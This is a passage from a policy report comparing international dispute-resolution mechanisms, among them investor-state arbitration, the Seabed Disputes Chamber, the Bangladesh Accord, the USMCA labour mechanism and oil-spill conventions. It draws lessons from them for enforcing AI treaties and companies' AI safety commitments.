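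Huawei started an ICSID arbitration against Sweden in January 2022, under the investment treaty between China and Sweden. It accused Sweden of discrimination that had "significantly harmed" its investment, according to The Star's *Huawei takes Sweden to court following 5G ban* (2022). It initially put its losses at 5.2 billion kronor, more than $500 million. Even if Huawei wins, Sweden is likely to pay compensation and keep its 5G ban.

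Sweden asked the tribunal to split the case, as the tribunal in the Australian case had done, but Transnational Dispute Management's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v Kingdom of Sweden ICSID Case No. ARB/22/2* (2023) records that the arbitrators refused in April 2023. Sweden therefore had to argue the whole case at once. The European Commission applied to take part as a non-party in 2024. The hearing ran in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) then allowed each side up to 135,000 words of written argument and set June 2025 as the deadline for the last submissions on costs. There was no sign of a published award by November 2026, nearly five years after Huawei filed.

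Earlier tribunals have examined security arguments. In 2011 India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas, partly to keep radio spectrum for its armed forces, and investors brought claims under two treaties, both of which had security clauses. In 2016 most members of one tribunal accepted India's security defence for 60% of the spectrum and found India liable over the rest. A second tribunal rejected the defence the next year.

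A government that excluded a foreign AI developer for security reasons could face a claim like Huawei's. It might have to show confidential intelligence to arbitrators, some of whom it did not choose, or defend itself without it.

### An eight-day review for exporters

The WTO's Agreement on Preshipment Inspection deals with a much smaller problem. In the 1980s and 1990s many developing countries hired private firms, such as the Swiss company SGS, to inspect goods before they left the exporting country. The inspectors checked quantity, quality and price, mainly to catch false invoices that importers used to evade duties or move money abroad. Exporters complained about delays and about inspectors who rejected prices that buyer and seller had agreed on.

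Article 4 lets the exporter or the inspection firm take such a dispute to an independent review. The exporter first complains to the firm. Two working days later, either side can ask for a panel of three people from an existing list. The firm and the exporter each choose one unaffiliated member, and the body that runs the review chooses an independent trade expert as chair. Neither side can object to the chair. If both sides prefer, that expert can decide alone.

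The panel considers only whether the firm and the exporter complied with the agreement during the inspection. It must decide within eight working days of the request unless the two sides agree to extend the deadline. The decision binds both sides, and the panel divides the costs according to the merits of the case.

The exporter can bring a case against the firm, but not against the government that hired it. A complaint about the government has to go through the ordinary WTO procedure. This limit may be one reason governments accepted the review.

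Exporters have hardly used this review procedure, which seems to have received no more than a handful of requests since it opened in 1996. The WTO set it up with the International Chamber of Commerce and a federation of inspection firms. The short deadline may encourage firms to settle complaints early, and exporters may hesitate to antagonize the inspectors who will check their next shipment. Demand has probably fallen too, because the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement has barred members since 2017 from requiring these inspections to classify or value goods for customs. The procedure shows that governments will accept a fast and binding review between private companies when the question is narrow, but it has had too few cases to show how well such a review works.

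### Mining companies at the Seabed Disputes Chamber

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of humankind. A company cannot claim them for itself. It needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority (ISA), a Jamaica-based organization of the convention's member states. It also needs sponsorship from a member state linked to it by nationality or control.

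Article 187 of the convention gives the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, jurisdiction over several kinds of dispute about seabed mining. States can bring cases there against one another or against the ISA. A company with a contract can sue the ISA over the contract or over acts that directly affect its legitimate interests, and the ISA can sue the company. A sponsored applicant can also challenge being refused a contract. If a dispute concerns only the interpretation of a contract, either side can normally take it to commercial arbitration.

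Article 189 limits the Chamber's powers over the regulator, the ISA. The Chamber may not replace the ISA's discretion with its own or strike down the ISA's rules. It can decide whether the ISA exceeded or misused its powers, or applied a rule in a particular case in breach of the contract or the convention, and it can award damages. Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would judgments of their own highest court.

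#### The sponsoring state's liability

The sponsoring state has a duty to ensure that the company complies with the contract and the convention, but it does not own the company's claim, as it would under espousal. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, worried that sponsoring a mining company could expose it to liabilities it could not pay. At Nauru's suggestion, the ISA asked the Chamber to explain the duty, and the Chamber did so in an advisory opinion on 1 February 2011.

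The Chamber held that the duty is one of due diligence. The state must adopt and enforce suitable laws, and a contract with the company is not enough. It also has direct duties, such as applying a precautionary approach and making sure the company assesses environmental impacts. The state is liable for damage only if it failed in its duties and that failure caused the damage.

Victims may not get full compensation if a mining company cannot pay for all the damage it causes and its sponsoring state did what was required. The Chamber suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund for such cases. It also refused to set generally lower standards for developing states, because companies might then register in whichever country regulated them least.

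#### The first cases

No company used the Chamber until June 2026, when Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML) filed separate cases against the ISA. Both are subsidiaries of The Metals Company of Canada and hold contracts to explore for metal-rich nodules in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

The dispute began when their parent, The Metals Company, sought permits from the United States, which has not joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters, and the company's American subsidiary applied for them. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the applications covered many of the areas in the ISA contracts. That July the ISA's council called for an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting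 their obligations.

All 21 contractors told the ISA that nothing put them at risk of non-compliance. Its technical commission nevertheless singled out two for further questions. In March 2026 the ISA asked NORI whether it had helped, or planned to help, anyone appropriate seabed resources outside the convention, and whether it had shared exploration data with others. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions and the procedure the commission would follow. The commission's chair replied that she could not answer until the members had met, and that meeting was after NORI's deadline to respond. NORI then sued, arguing that the ISA was denying it due process.

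The ISA replied that it had only asked questions, and that the convention's drafters had not wanted judges to micromanage the ISA. It also tried to keep Nauru out of the first stage of the case, but the Chamber held that a sponsoring state's right under Article 190 to submit written and oral statements applied from the start. Nauru's vice-president spoke in support of NORI at the hearing in July. Nauru was free to disagree with NORI but could not withdraw the company's case.

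On 18 July, six weeks after the filing, the Chamber unanimously ordered interim measures in both cases. ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the order in NORI's case, requires the ISA to follow due process and explain its procedure and questions, so that NORI can give a meaningful answer in a reasonable time. The companies had also asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry, but it did not. The Chamber found only that it appeared to have jurisdiction and that the right to due process was plausible. It did not decide whether the companies had broken their contracts, so the ISA can still win the main case.

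Two days later the ISA's council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. The case did not visibly hurt NORI's application, though the ISA had promised the Chamber that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry.

Lawyers for companies see the orders as a significant gain. HSF Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) notes that contractors can now challenge the ISA early in an inquiry. That could slow the regulator, especially if companies bring a case over each request for information. But the Chamber acted quickly and left the inquiry open, so the delay here may be modest. The ISA could have avoided much of the dispute by explaining its questions in April.

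### What companies accept in return

| | Investor–state arbitration | Preshipment review | Seabed Disputes Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Foreign investors | Exporters and inspection firms | Contractors and sponsored applicants, as well as states and the ISA |
| Against whom | The host government | Each other | Mainly the ISA, if a company files |
| Subject | Almost any government measure that harms an investment | One inspection | Contracts and activities in seabed mining |
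| Main remedy | Compensation | Binding decision within days | Orders, damages or both |
| Duties the company accepts | Usually none under the treaty | To follow the inspection rules | Contract terms, supervision and liability |

The companies with the broadest right to bring a case gave up the least to get it. Philip Morris could challenge a national health law without promising Australia anything under the treaty, although it had to obey Australian law like any other business. NORI can challenge only the conduct of its regulator, the ISA, in one industry, and it had to find a sponsor and sign a contract to get that right. The ISA can fine NORI for serious violations, or suspend or end the contract, and can sue it before the same judges.

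That bargain makes it easier to justify letting a company use an international court, since the ISA could otherwise punish a contractor that had nowhere to appeal. An AI agreement could likewise limit standing to developers that accept a licence and inspections, but it would have to deal with corporate groups. Philip Morris moved shares between subsidiaries to acquire a treaty right. The Metals Company's American subsidiary has no contract with the ISA, so the ISA can question NORI about the group's plans but cannot bring the American company before the Chamber as a contractor.

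## Where can companies be made to answer?

The International Seabed Authority can sue a mining company because the company signed a contract that allows such suits. Clothing brands accepted a similar risk after a factory collapse in Bangladesh, when they signed a contract with unions rather than a regulator.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building outside Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands that bought clothes from Bangladesh signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and their Bangladeshi affiliates. Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected the factories, and each brand had to make its suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. The brands also had to negotiate terms under which suppliers could afford the repairs.

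The Accord was a private contract that no government signed, although Bangladesh's government helped negotiate and oversee it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, chaired the steering committee, and the brands and the unions each had three representatives on it.

Article 5 sent any dispute first to this committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration. The winner could enforce the award under the New York Convention, which commits some 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitral awards, so a union could collect from a brand in the courts of the brand's home country. Campaign groups had signed only as witnesses, and factory owners and individual workers had not signed at all, so none of them could bring a dispute.

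The drafters had worked quickly and left problems in the clause. It referred to a model law, which is a template for national legislation, instead of a set of arbitration rules. A 2013 blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, noted that the clause allowed arbitration only as an appeal, which might limit arbitrators to correcting the committee's errors. The post predicted that the parties would manage despite these problems.

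IndustriALL and UNI tested the clause in 2016 by bringing two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague (2016-36 and 2016-37), each against a global fashion brand. The PCA's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) sets out the claims, with the brands' names blacked out. The unions alleged that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time and had not negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. They wanted the brands to put the cost of the repairs into escrow and give workers extra pay for the danger.

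The steering committee had already considered both complaints without reaching a majority. In the second case, its three union members found that the complaint had merit and its three brand members disagreed. Both brands then argued that the unions could not go to arbitration because there was no committee decision to appeal. If that argument had succeeded, the brands' representatives could have blocked any case by voting together, much as an importing government can block an IPPC expert committee by refusing to agree on its terms of reference.

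The tribunal rejected the objection on 4 September 2017. It found that Article 5 set no requirements for the content of a decision, and that a 21-day limit gave little reason to expect a long written judgment. The committee had investigated, heard from the brands and recorded the outcome in writing. The tribunal also refused the brands' request for blanket confidentiality, citing the public's interest in an agreement that covered more than 1,600 factories and two million workers.

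The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arbitrations under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* announced hearings for the first half of 2018, but both brands settled first. One settled in December 2017 on confidential terms. The other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund for supply-chain workers. The unions secured this money about a year and a half after their first filing, which compares well with most of the WTO cases described earlier. But no arbitrator has ruled on how much a brand must do to get a supplier's building repaired.

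### The successor agreement

The unions and brands have replaced the Accord several times. Labour groups supported the idea but disliked the procedure. Global Labor Justice's *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* describes it as too expensive, too slow and not very transparent. The current version, the International Accord (2023), addresses some of these complaints. A member of its secretariat first investigates and tries to settle the dispute. If the steering committee cannot find a solution both sides accept, it must issue a decision on the merits. The two sides can try mediation before arbitration, and one jointly chosen arbitrator replaces the panel of three. The clause also names a set of rules written for labour disputes and keeps the PCA as administrator.

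Brands and unions still have equal numbers on the committee, so it can still deadlock. The 2017 ruling suggests that a deadlock would not stop a case, though a new arbitrator would not have to follow that ruling.

No arbitration under the later agreements seems to have become public. This could be because brands now comply, the secretariat settles disputes early, or unions find even the simpler procedure too costly. The current agreement covers Bangladesh and Pakistan and runs until the end of 2026. It then renews for three years unless one side gave notice by early October.

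A brand can avoid arbitration by not signing the Accord. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the original Accord and joined a separate safety scheme in which unions had no right to take them to arbitration. A signatory is also no longer bound if it stops buying from every country in the programme.

### A complaint about one factory

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, can put pressure on a company even if the company has not agreed to anything. Its rapid response labour mechanism deals with one workplace at a time. Bown and Claussen (2024), in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, explain that it was designed to address Mexican workers' labour rights. Many Mexican employers had signed contracts with compliant unions that their workers had never chosen.

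According to USTR, any interested party can petition the US government with sufficient, credible evidence that a workplace is denying workers the right to organize or bargain collectively. US officials have 30 days to review the petition. If they accept it, the United States asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 10 days to agree and must finish the investigation within 45 days of the request. If Mexico confirms the problem, the two governments negotiate a plan to fix it, which can include measures such as rehiring dismissed workers. If the governments disagree, the United States can ask for a panel of three labour experts.

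The United States can put pressure on the factory well before any penalty applies. When it asks for the review, it can suspend the final calculation of customs duty on the factory's goods, so importers do not know what they will owe. According to USTR's *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism*, the goods can eventually lose USMCA tariff benefits, face other penalties and, for repeat offenders, be banned from entry. These penalties fall on the goods of the company that caused the complaint, whereas US retaliation over hormone-treated beef hit the makers of Roquefort cheese, who had not caused the dispute.

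Every case so far has concerned a workplace in Mexico, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker by an association of trade-compliance professionals, so Mexico is still the only respondent. The rules also favour the United States, since Mexico can complain about an American workplace only if that workplace is under an enforced order of the US labour board.

### The Camino Rojo gold mine

On 24 June 2024 the Mexican miners' union Los Mineros filed a petition about the Camino Rojo mine in Zacatecas, which belongs to the Canadian company Orla Mining. The union accused managers of favouring a rival union and said workers who supported Los Mineros had received threats of violence. Mexico investigated that autumn at the United States' request. It found signs of employer interference but no evidence for the other allegations, and its labour ministry said it could not investigate possible crimes.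 In December the United States asked for a panel.

Mexico told the panel that the threats were a matter for criminal law and that the United States had not proved that the mechanism covered the mine. An earlier panel had given the second argument some support by saying that the United States must prove exports from the particular mine. That case, over the San Martín mine, was the first to reach a panel, and the United States lost it (Kagan 2024, *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*). The panel found that it had no jurisdiction and left open how far back in time a complaint can reach.

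American customs records showed that Orla had sent gold to the United States, but not which mine it came from. The USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel's *Panel's Final Determination* (2026) records that the panel asked the mine about this. The published version redacts the reply, but the panel later found that Camino Rojo's gold had reached the United States. The company may therefore have supplied the evidence that brought its own mine under the mechanism.

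The panel had also invited the mine and both unions to send written submissions as "non-governmental entities". This gave the company more chance to be heard than the IPPC gives a mango exporter, but much less than the fashion brands had in The Hague, where each brand chose one of the three arbitrators. The two delegations listed for the hearing in Mexico City included only government officials.

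The panel published its ruling on 26 March 2026, 21 months after the petition. It found that the mine had interfered in union affairs and tolerated the intimidation of workers, and that neither Mexico nor the company had done enough to put this right. The US Department of Labor's *US gets 2nd win in front of US-Mexico-Canada Agreement panel* (2026) says the proceedings supported claims that the mine had hired a known drug trafficker to break up union meetings with armed men.

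Mexico's government rejected the ruling, and two of its ministers disputed it publicly. Orla nevertheless announced in May that it would replace the mine's general manager, give Los Mineros access to the site and retrain its staff. The company presumably did so because the penalties would have applied to its gold. Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour-rights group, complains that the plan lacks a strong commitment to protect workers still in hiding after death threats.

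The same group reports that the United Steelworkers filed a parallel complaint with the Canadian government in November 2024. Canada did not ask Mexico to investigate until April 2026, after the American case had ended. Anyone can petition, but governments still decide whether and when to act, as they do with ordinary trade petitions.

### How well the mechanism works

The United States had brought 51 cases under the rapid-response labour mechanism of the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement by 28 October 2026, 14 of them that year, according to Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026). Mexico's official register listed 52 by 12 November, and El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026) reported another, against Polygroup, a week later. Panels have published three rulings, two in favour of the United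 States and one in favour of Mexico.

ICPA puts the typical case at about 75 days from the petition. That is also exactly what the timetable allows for the American and Mexican reviews together. Its own record of recent cases shows that many take far longer:

| Workplace | Petition | Latest main result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peñasquito mine | 13 May 2026 | Repair plan reported, 6 August 2026 | Under 3 months |
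| Grupo Yazaki, car wiring | 20 October 2025 | Case closed, 13 August 2026 | Almost 10 months |
| Corporación de Occidente, tyres | 28 October 2025 | Repair plan announced, 2 October 2026 | 11 months |
| Camino Rojo mine | 24 June 2024 | Panel ruling published, 26 March 2026 | 21 months |
| Akwel Juárez | 24 October 2024 | Case closed, 28 September 2026 | 23 months |

A company can change its behaviour well before a case closes, so workers in the longer cases may have benefited before the end. At Akwel Juárez, Mexico found a denial of rights within 11 weeks, and most of the remaining time went on carrying out the plan and checking the results.

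By July 2025, USTR was claiming that 26 resolutions under its own programme had directly benefited nearly 45,000 workers and produced more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. The American Economic Liberties Project, a US campaign group, found in its *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) that companies had reinstated dismissed workers in nearly two-thirds of concluded cases. But in most cases begun since 2023, workers had not gained a new union or collective agreement.

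Half of the 32 cases that had ended by mid-2025 were settled during Mexico's review, often without a formal plan. This may help explain why Mexico's labour ministry has announced the completion of a repair plan in only four cases, as El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026) reports.

The governments can also end a case that has reached a panel. They did so in November 2026 with a memorandum about Industrias Tecnos, an ammunition maker, according to El Economista's *Frenan panel laboral del T-MEC tras acuerdo entre México y Estados Unidos* (2026). The United States had requested the panel almost two years earlier.

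Companies have reason to complain about the procedure too. A factory's customers may face uncertain duties before anyone independent has examined the evidence, and the company must rely on Mexico to argue its case. Mexican employers and some union leaders call for fairer procedures and strict rules of evidence, according to El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026). The American Economic Liberties Project wants almost the opposite, including a shorter Mexican review, but agrees that the mechanism should apply equally to all three countries.

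Neither side got its reforms in the USMCA's first six-year review. On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) explains that the agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year unless all three countries agree to extend it. The United States and Mexico were still in talks in late November, with labour on the agenda, but the mechanism's rules have not changed. The US trade representative expects labour questions to need more work in 2027.

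An AI agreement could likewise allow complaints about a single site, such as a data centre where a developer is suspected of a forbidden training run. It would need some equivalent of the customs duty as a penalty, such as a restriction on selling the developer's models abroad. That restriction would have little effect on a developer that served only its home market.

### Complaints under the OECD Guidelines

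The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from about 50 governments to companies that operate in or from their countries. They cover matters such as human rights, labour and the environment. The Guidelines date from 1976, and a 2023 revision extended their advice on preventing harm to cover the development and use of technology.

Each government must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies. A union, campaign group or individual with a legitimate interest in the matter can complain without a government's support. If the office decides that the complaint deserves a closer look, it offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end. The company can refuse to take part, and the office cannot award damages or compel anyone to produce documents.

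Some offices say whether a company failed to follow the Guidelines. The US office does not, which limits what a complaint there about an American AI developer could achieve. China has not adopted the Guidelines, but a Chinese company can still face a complaint in a country that has adopted them if it operates there.

Complainants have used the procedure more than 600 times since 2000 and have occasionally received money. Cambodian families who had lost land to a sugar plantation complained in Australia in 2014 about ANZ, a bank that had lent to the project. The Australian office criticized the bank in 2018, and in 2020 ANZ agreed to give the families its gross profit from the loan. Companies can also be penalized for refusing to take part. In 2015 Canada stopped giving diplomatic help with trade to a mining company that had ignored a complaint about its operations in Tibet.

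Complaints about digital technology have mostly concerned surveillance and social media. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British office that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. The office concluded that Gamma had no proper human-rights policy and did not adequately check the risks of its sales, but it could not establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain. A tribunal that could demand sales records might have settled the question.

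A Swiss group complained in 2020 about the bank UBS and its links to Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. The next year, young Rohingya refugees complained about Meta, Facebook's parent company, whose algorithms they blamed for spreading hatred against their people in Myanmar. They wanted Meta to pay for education in the refugee camps, which it had already declined to do. That complaint is probably the closest to an AI case, since it concerns the content an automated system promoted. No office appears to have ruled on how a company trained an advanced AI model.

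### Paying for an oil spill

Some treaties, such as the 1992 conventions on oil pollution from tankers, leave the dispute to national courts but settle in advance who pays. Under these conventions, a ship's registered owner must pay for pollution damage even if nobody was careless, with a few exceptions such as war. Fishermen, hotel owners and governments can claim. They must sue in a country where the damage occurred, and the courts of the other member states must generally enforce the judgment.

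In return, the owner has to pay only up to a limit, which rises with the size of the ship from about $6 million for a small tanker to about $125 million for the largest. The owner loses this protection if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result. Most tankers must carry insurance up to the limit, and victims can sue the insurer directly. A separate international fund, paid for by companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea, raises the total available to about $280 million.

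The limits proved far too low when the *Prestige* broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The owner's insurance and the fund together made about €170 million available, while Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion. In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court held that the owner had been reckless and could not limit its liability. It also held the insurer liable for up to $1 billion, and the insurer then spent years resisting payment in the English courts.

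Six months after the spill, governments agreed on a supplementary fund, which raises the total to about $1 billion for countries that join. The fund system has dealt with more than 150 incidents since 1978 and settles most claims without a trial. The nuclear liability conventions similarly make the plant's operator liable regardless of fault, usually up to a limit, and send claims to the courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened.

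A similar treaty for AI would suit harm with identifiable victims, such as a hospital that had to close because a developer's model attacked its computers. But an attack is harder to trace to a model than oil is to a tanker, especially if others have copied or modified the model. Liability would also do little about a forbidden training run that had not yet hurt anyone, because nobody would have a loss to claim for.

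### When the company refuses

| | Accords | Rapid response | OECD complaints | Oil-spill conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The company, by signing | Governments, by treaty | Governments; the company may refuse to take part | Governments, by treaty |
| Who may complain | Unions and brands that signed | Anyone may petition, but only a government can file | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Anyone with a covered loss |
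| Force of the result | Binding award | Penalties on the workplace's goods | Agreement or public statement | Court judgment, usually capped |
| Record | Two known arbitrations, both settled | At least 52 cases | More than 600 complaints | More than 150 incidents |

The Accords give unions the strongest means of holding a company to account, but only if the company signs. In Bangladesh, brands signed after more than a thousand deaths had made it embarrassing to refuse. The rapid response mechanism and the oil-spill conventions work without the company's signature because governments control access to something the company needs. Mexican factories need the American market, and tankers need ports, which must check that visiting ships are insured. A developer that can sell its model and rent computing power without the approval of any treaty member would have little reason to cooperate.

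## What do existing and proposed AI agreements say about disputes?

The first treaty devoted to AI that would legally bind governments is not yet in force, and its clause on disputes is a single sentence about negotiation. Governments have put articles on AI into a few trade agreements, and some companies have signed promises of their own. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how developers train AI systems and set procedures for accusing a government of a breach.

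### The fight over private companies

The Council of Europe, whose human rights court ruled for Google against Russia, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its members to make sure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not ban any particular model or limit the computing power a developer may use.

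The negotiators nearly failed to agree on whether the treaty should cover private companies. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a note by an American law firm, describes a stalemate early that year. The United States wanted the obligations to apply only to public bodies unless a government opted its companies in. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed, and the group threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted them out.

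Either version would have let a government exempt its companies, so the two sides were largely arguing about the default. The default still mattered, because a government that opts its companies out has to do so publicly. Companies could follow the argument because the Council of Europe admitted private-sector representatives to the negotiations as observers.

Under the compromise in Article 3, every member must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, a government must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which.

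By late October 2026, only three signatories had made such a declaration, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

The grounds for a complaint about a company would depend on that choice. If a Norwegian firm's hiring software discriminated against women, another member could accuse Norway of failing to apply the convention's principle of equality. If the firm were Ukrainian, the member would have to argue that the Ukrainian government's measures were not "appropriate", which is a much vaguer standard.

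The convention leaves out some of the conduct that worries governments most. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion alone would probably cause a dispute over a secret training run to fail.

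### Negotiation abroad and remedies at home

Under Article 29, governments that disagree about the convention must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. They can turn to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of members, which can help them reach a friendly settlement and recommend how to interpret the text. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, says that the conference is not a court and cannot impose penalties. It could still influence governments over time by monitoring what they do and developing shared expectations.

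A government that wants a binding ruling therefore needs the other side's agreement. If the respondent rejects arbitration and every other method, the claimant can only keep talking or raise the matter at the conference. A company cannot start this process or be its target. It might get to speak at a public hearing, which the convention allows the conference to hold.

The Council of Europe (2026) has also signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI, so it is willing to deal with a company directly. But Article 29 of the convention covers only disputes between members, and Microsoft cannot become a member.

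People harmed by an AI system get more from the convention, although they have to seek remedies in their own country. Article 14 requires members to provide accessible and effective remedies for human-rights violations that result from AI systems, to the extent that their other international obligations already require such remedies. Members must also ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision the system made or substantially influenced, and can complain to a competent authority.

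Suppose a city's software wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit. She could ask what part the software played, challenge the decision and complain to the national authority, but she could not take the city or the software company to the Conference of the Parties. If the national courts failed her, she might be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but her case would be against her country, under the European Convention on Human Rights.

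Under the EU's AI Act, companies can make complaints or be the subject of them. A company that suspects a breach can complain to a national market-surveillance authority. A business that builds its product on another firm's general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission about the model's developer. The Commission can fine the developer, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's court. Companies have no standing under the convention, but they can have rights and duties under the law that implements it.

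### Why the convention is not in force

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). As of late October, it was the only one of the 21 signatories to have done so. The convention takes effect about three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Even if four more governments had ratified it on 30 November, it would not have taken effect before March 2027.

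The EU's ratification does not count towards the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The EU's 27 countries are among the Council's 46 members, but none has signed individually. The three ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Portfolio's article discusses the work of Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly expresses support for an idea. Signing improves a government's reputation without yet requiring it to change its laws. Ratification takes more work, often including a vote in parliament. Some governments may also be in no hurry to set up a conference that will monitor them.

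### An AI article that governments can take to arbitration

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) has a stronger dispute procedure. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed this trade agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. A government can ask for consultations and mediation and then take the dispute to arbitration. An annex exempts four articles from this procedure, including those on moving data across borders and on where companies must keep their servers. The article on AI is not exempt, so Singapore could in principle take Chile to arbitration over AI.

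Singapore would have trouble finding a breach. Article 8.2 says that governments "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI, and to take international principles such as transparency and fairness into account when they adopt one. Singapore would therefore have to show that Chile had made no real effort. A Singaporean developer shut out of Chile might find better arguments in the excluded articles, for example if Chile required it to keep its servers in the country. In either case, the developer would need its government to file.

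### Promises that companies signed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, China's Zhipu AI and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

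The developers made commitments close to what an AI safety agreement would have to require of them. But the commitments are voluntary and do not name anyone to hear complaints.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments, *TIME* reported. They objected that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing detailed information about its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. Nobody had the authority under the commitments to decide who was right.

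Unlike the brands in the Bangladesh Accord, the Seoul companies cannot be taken to arbitration over their promises. If one of them trained a model it could not make safe, neither a rival that had stopped its own project out of caution nor a government that hosted the summit would have a claim against it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump, and foreign governments are not involved. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he also said he would name someone to oversee it. An overseer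 might well listen to a rival company or a worried employee, but the accord gives neither a right to a decision.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences under other laws. American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The Commission might treat broken safety promises the same way if they were published. A rival could send the Commission evidence but could not make it bring a case, much like a company that petitions the US Trade Representative.

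### Disputes over a cap on computing power

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty under which governments would ban AI systems developed with more than a set amount of computation. Governments would also regulate somewhat smaller systems and require their developers to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments.

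Article XII covers disputes "between two or more States Parties". These governments must consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, in accordance with Article 33 of the UN Charter. Article 33 lists methods such as mediation, conciliation, arbitration and courts, but makes none of them compulsory. Miotti's clause is therefore about as weak as the one in the Council of Europe's convention, which does not even contain a ban. Miotti's clause also has no deadline, so two governments could still be discussing a forbidden training run when the developer finished it.

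Governments would have a second option under Article II, which commits them to investigate credible threats and to report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspect of developing a highly dangerous system. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Both countries are home to leading developers, so a report about one of their companies could easily lead to no action.

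Under the draft, developers would mainly supply information. Article VIII would set up a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for civilian developers, who would have to share any evidence of dangerous AI development or suspected breaches of the treaty. A company that learned a foreign rival was exceeding the cap would have to report it, but would have no right to an answer and could not bring the dispute itself. Under Article XI, each government would accept responsibility for regulating the developers in its jurisdiction.

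Under the draft treaty, governments would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that checks compliance. They could strengthen the treaty by giving that agency a proper complaints procedure. Until they did, the treaty would depend on governments being willing to accuse one another and agree on how to settle the dispute.

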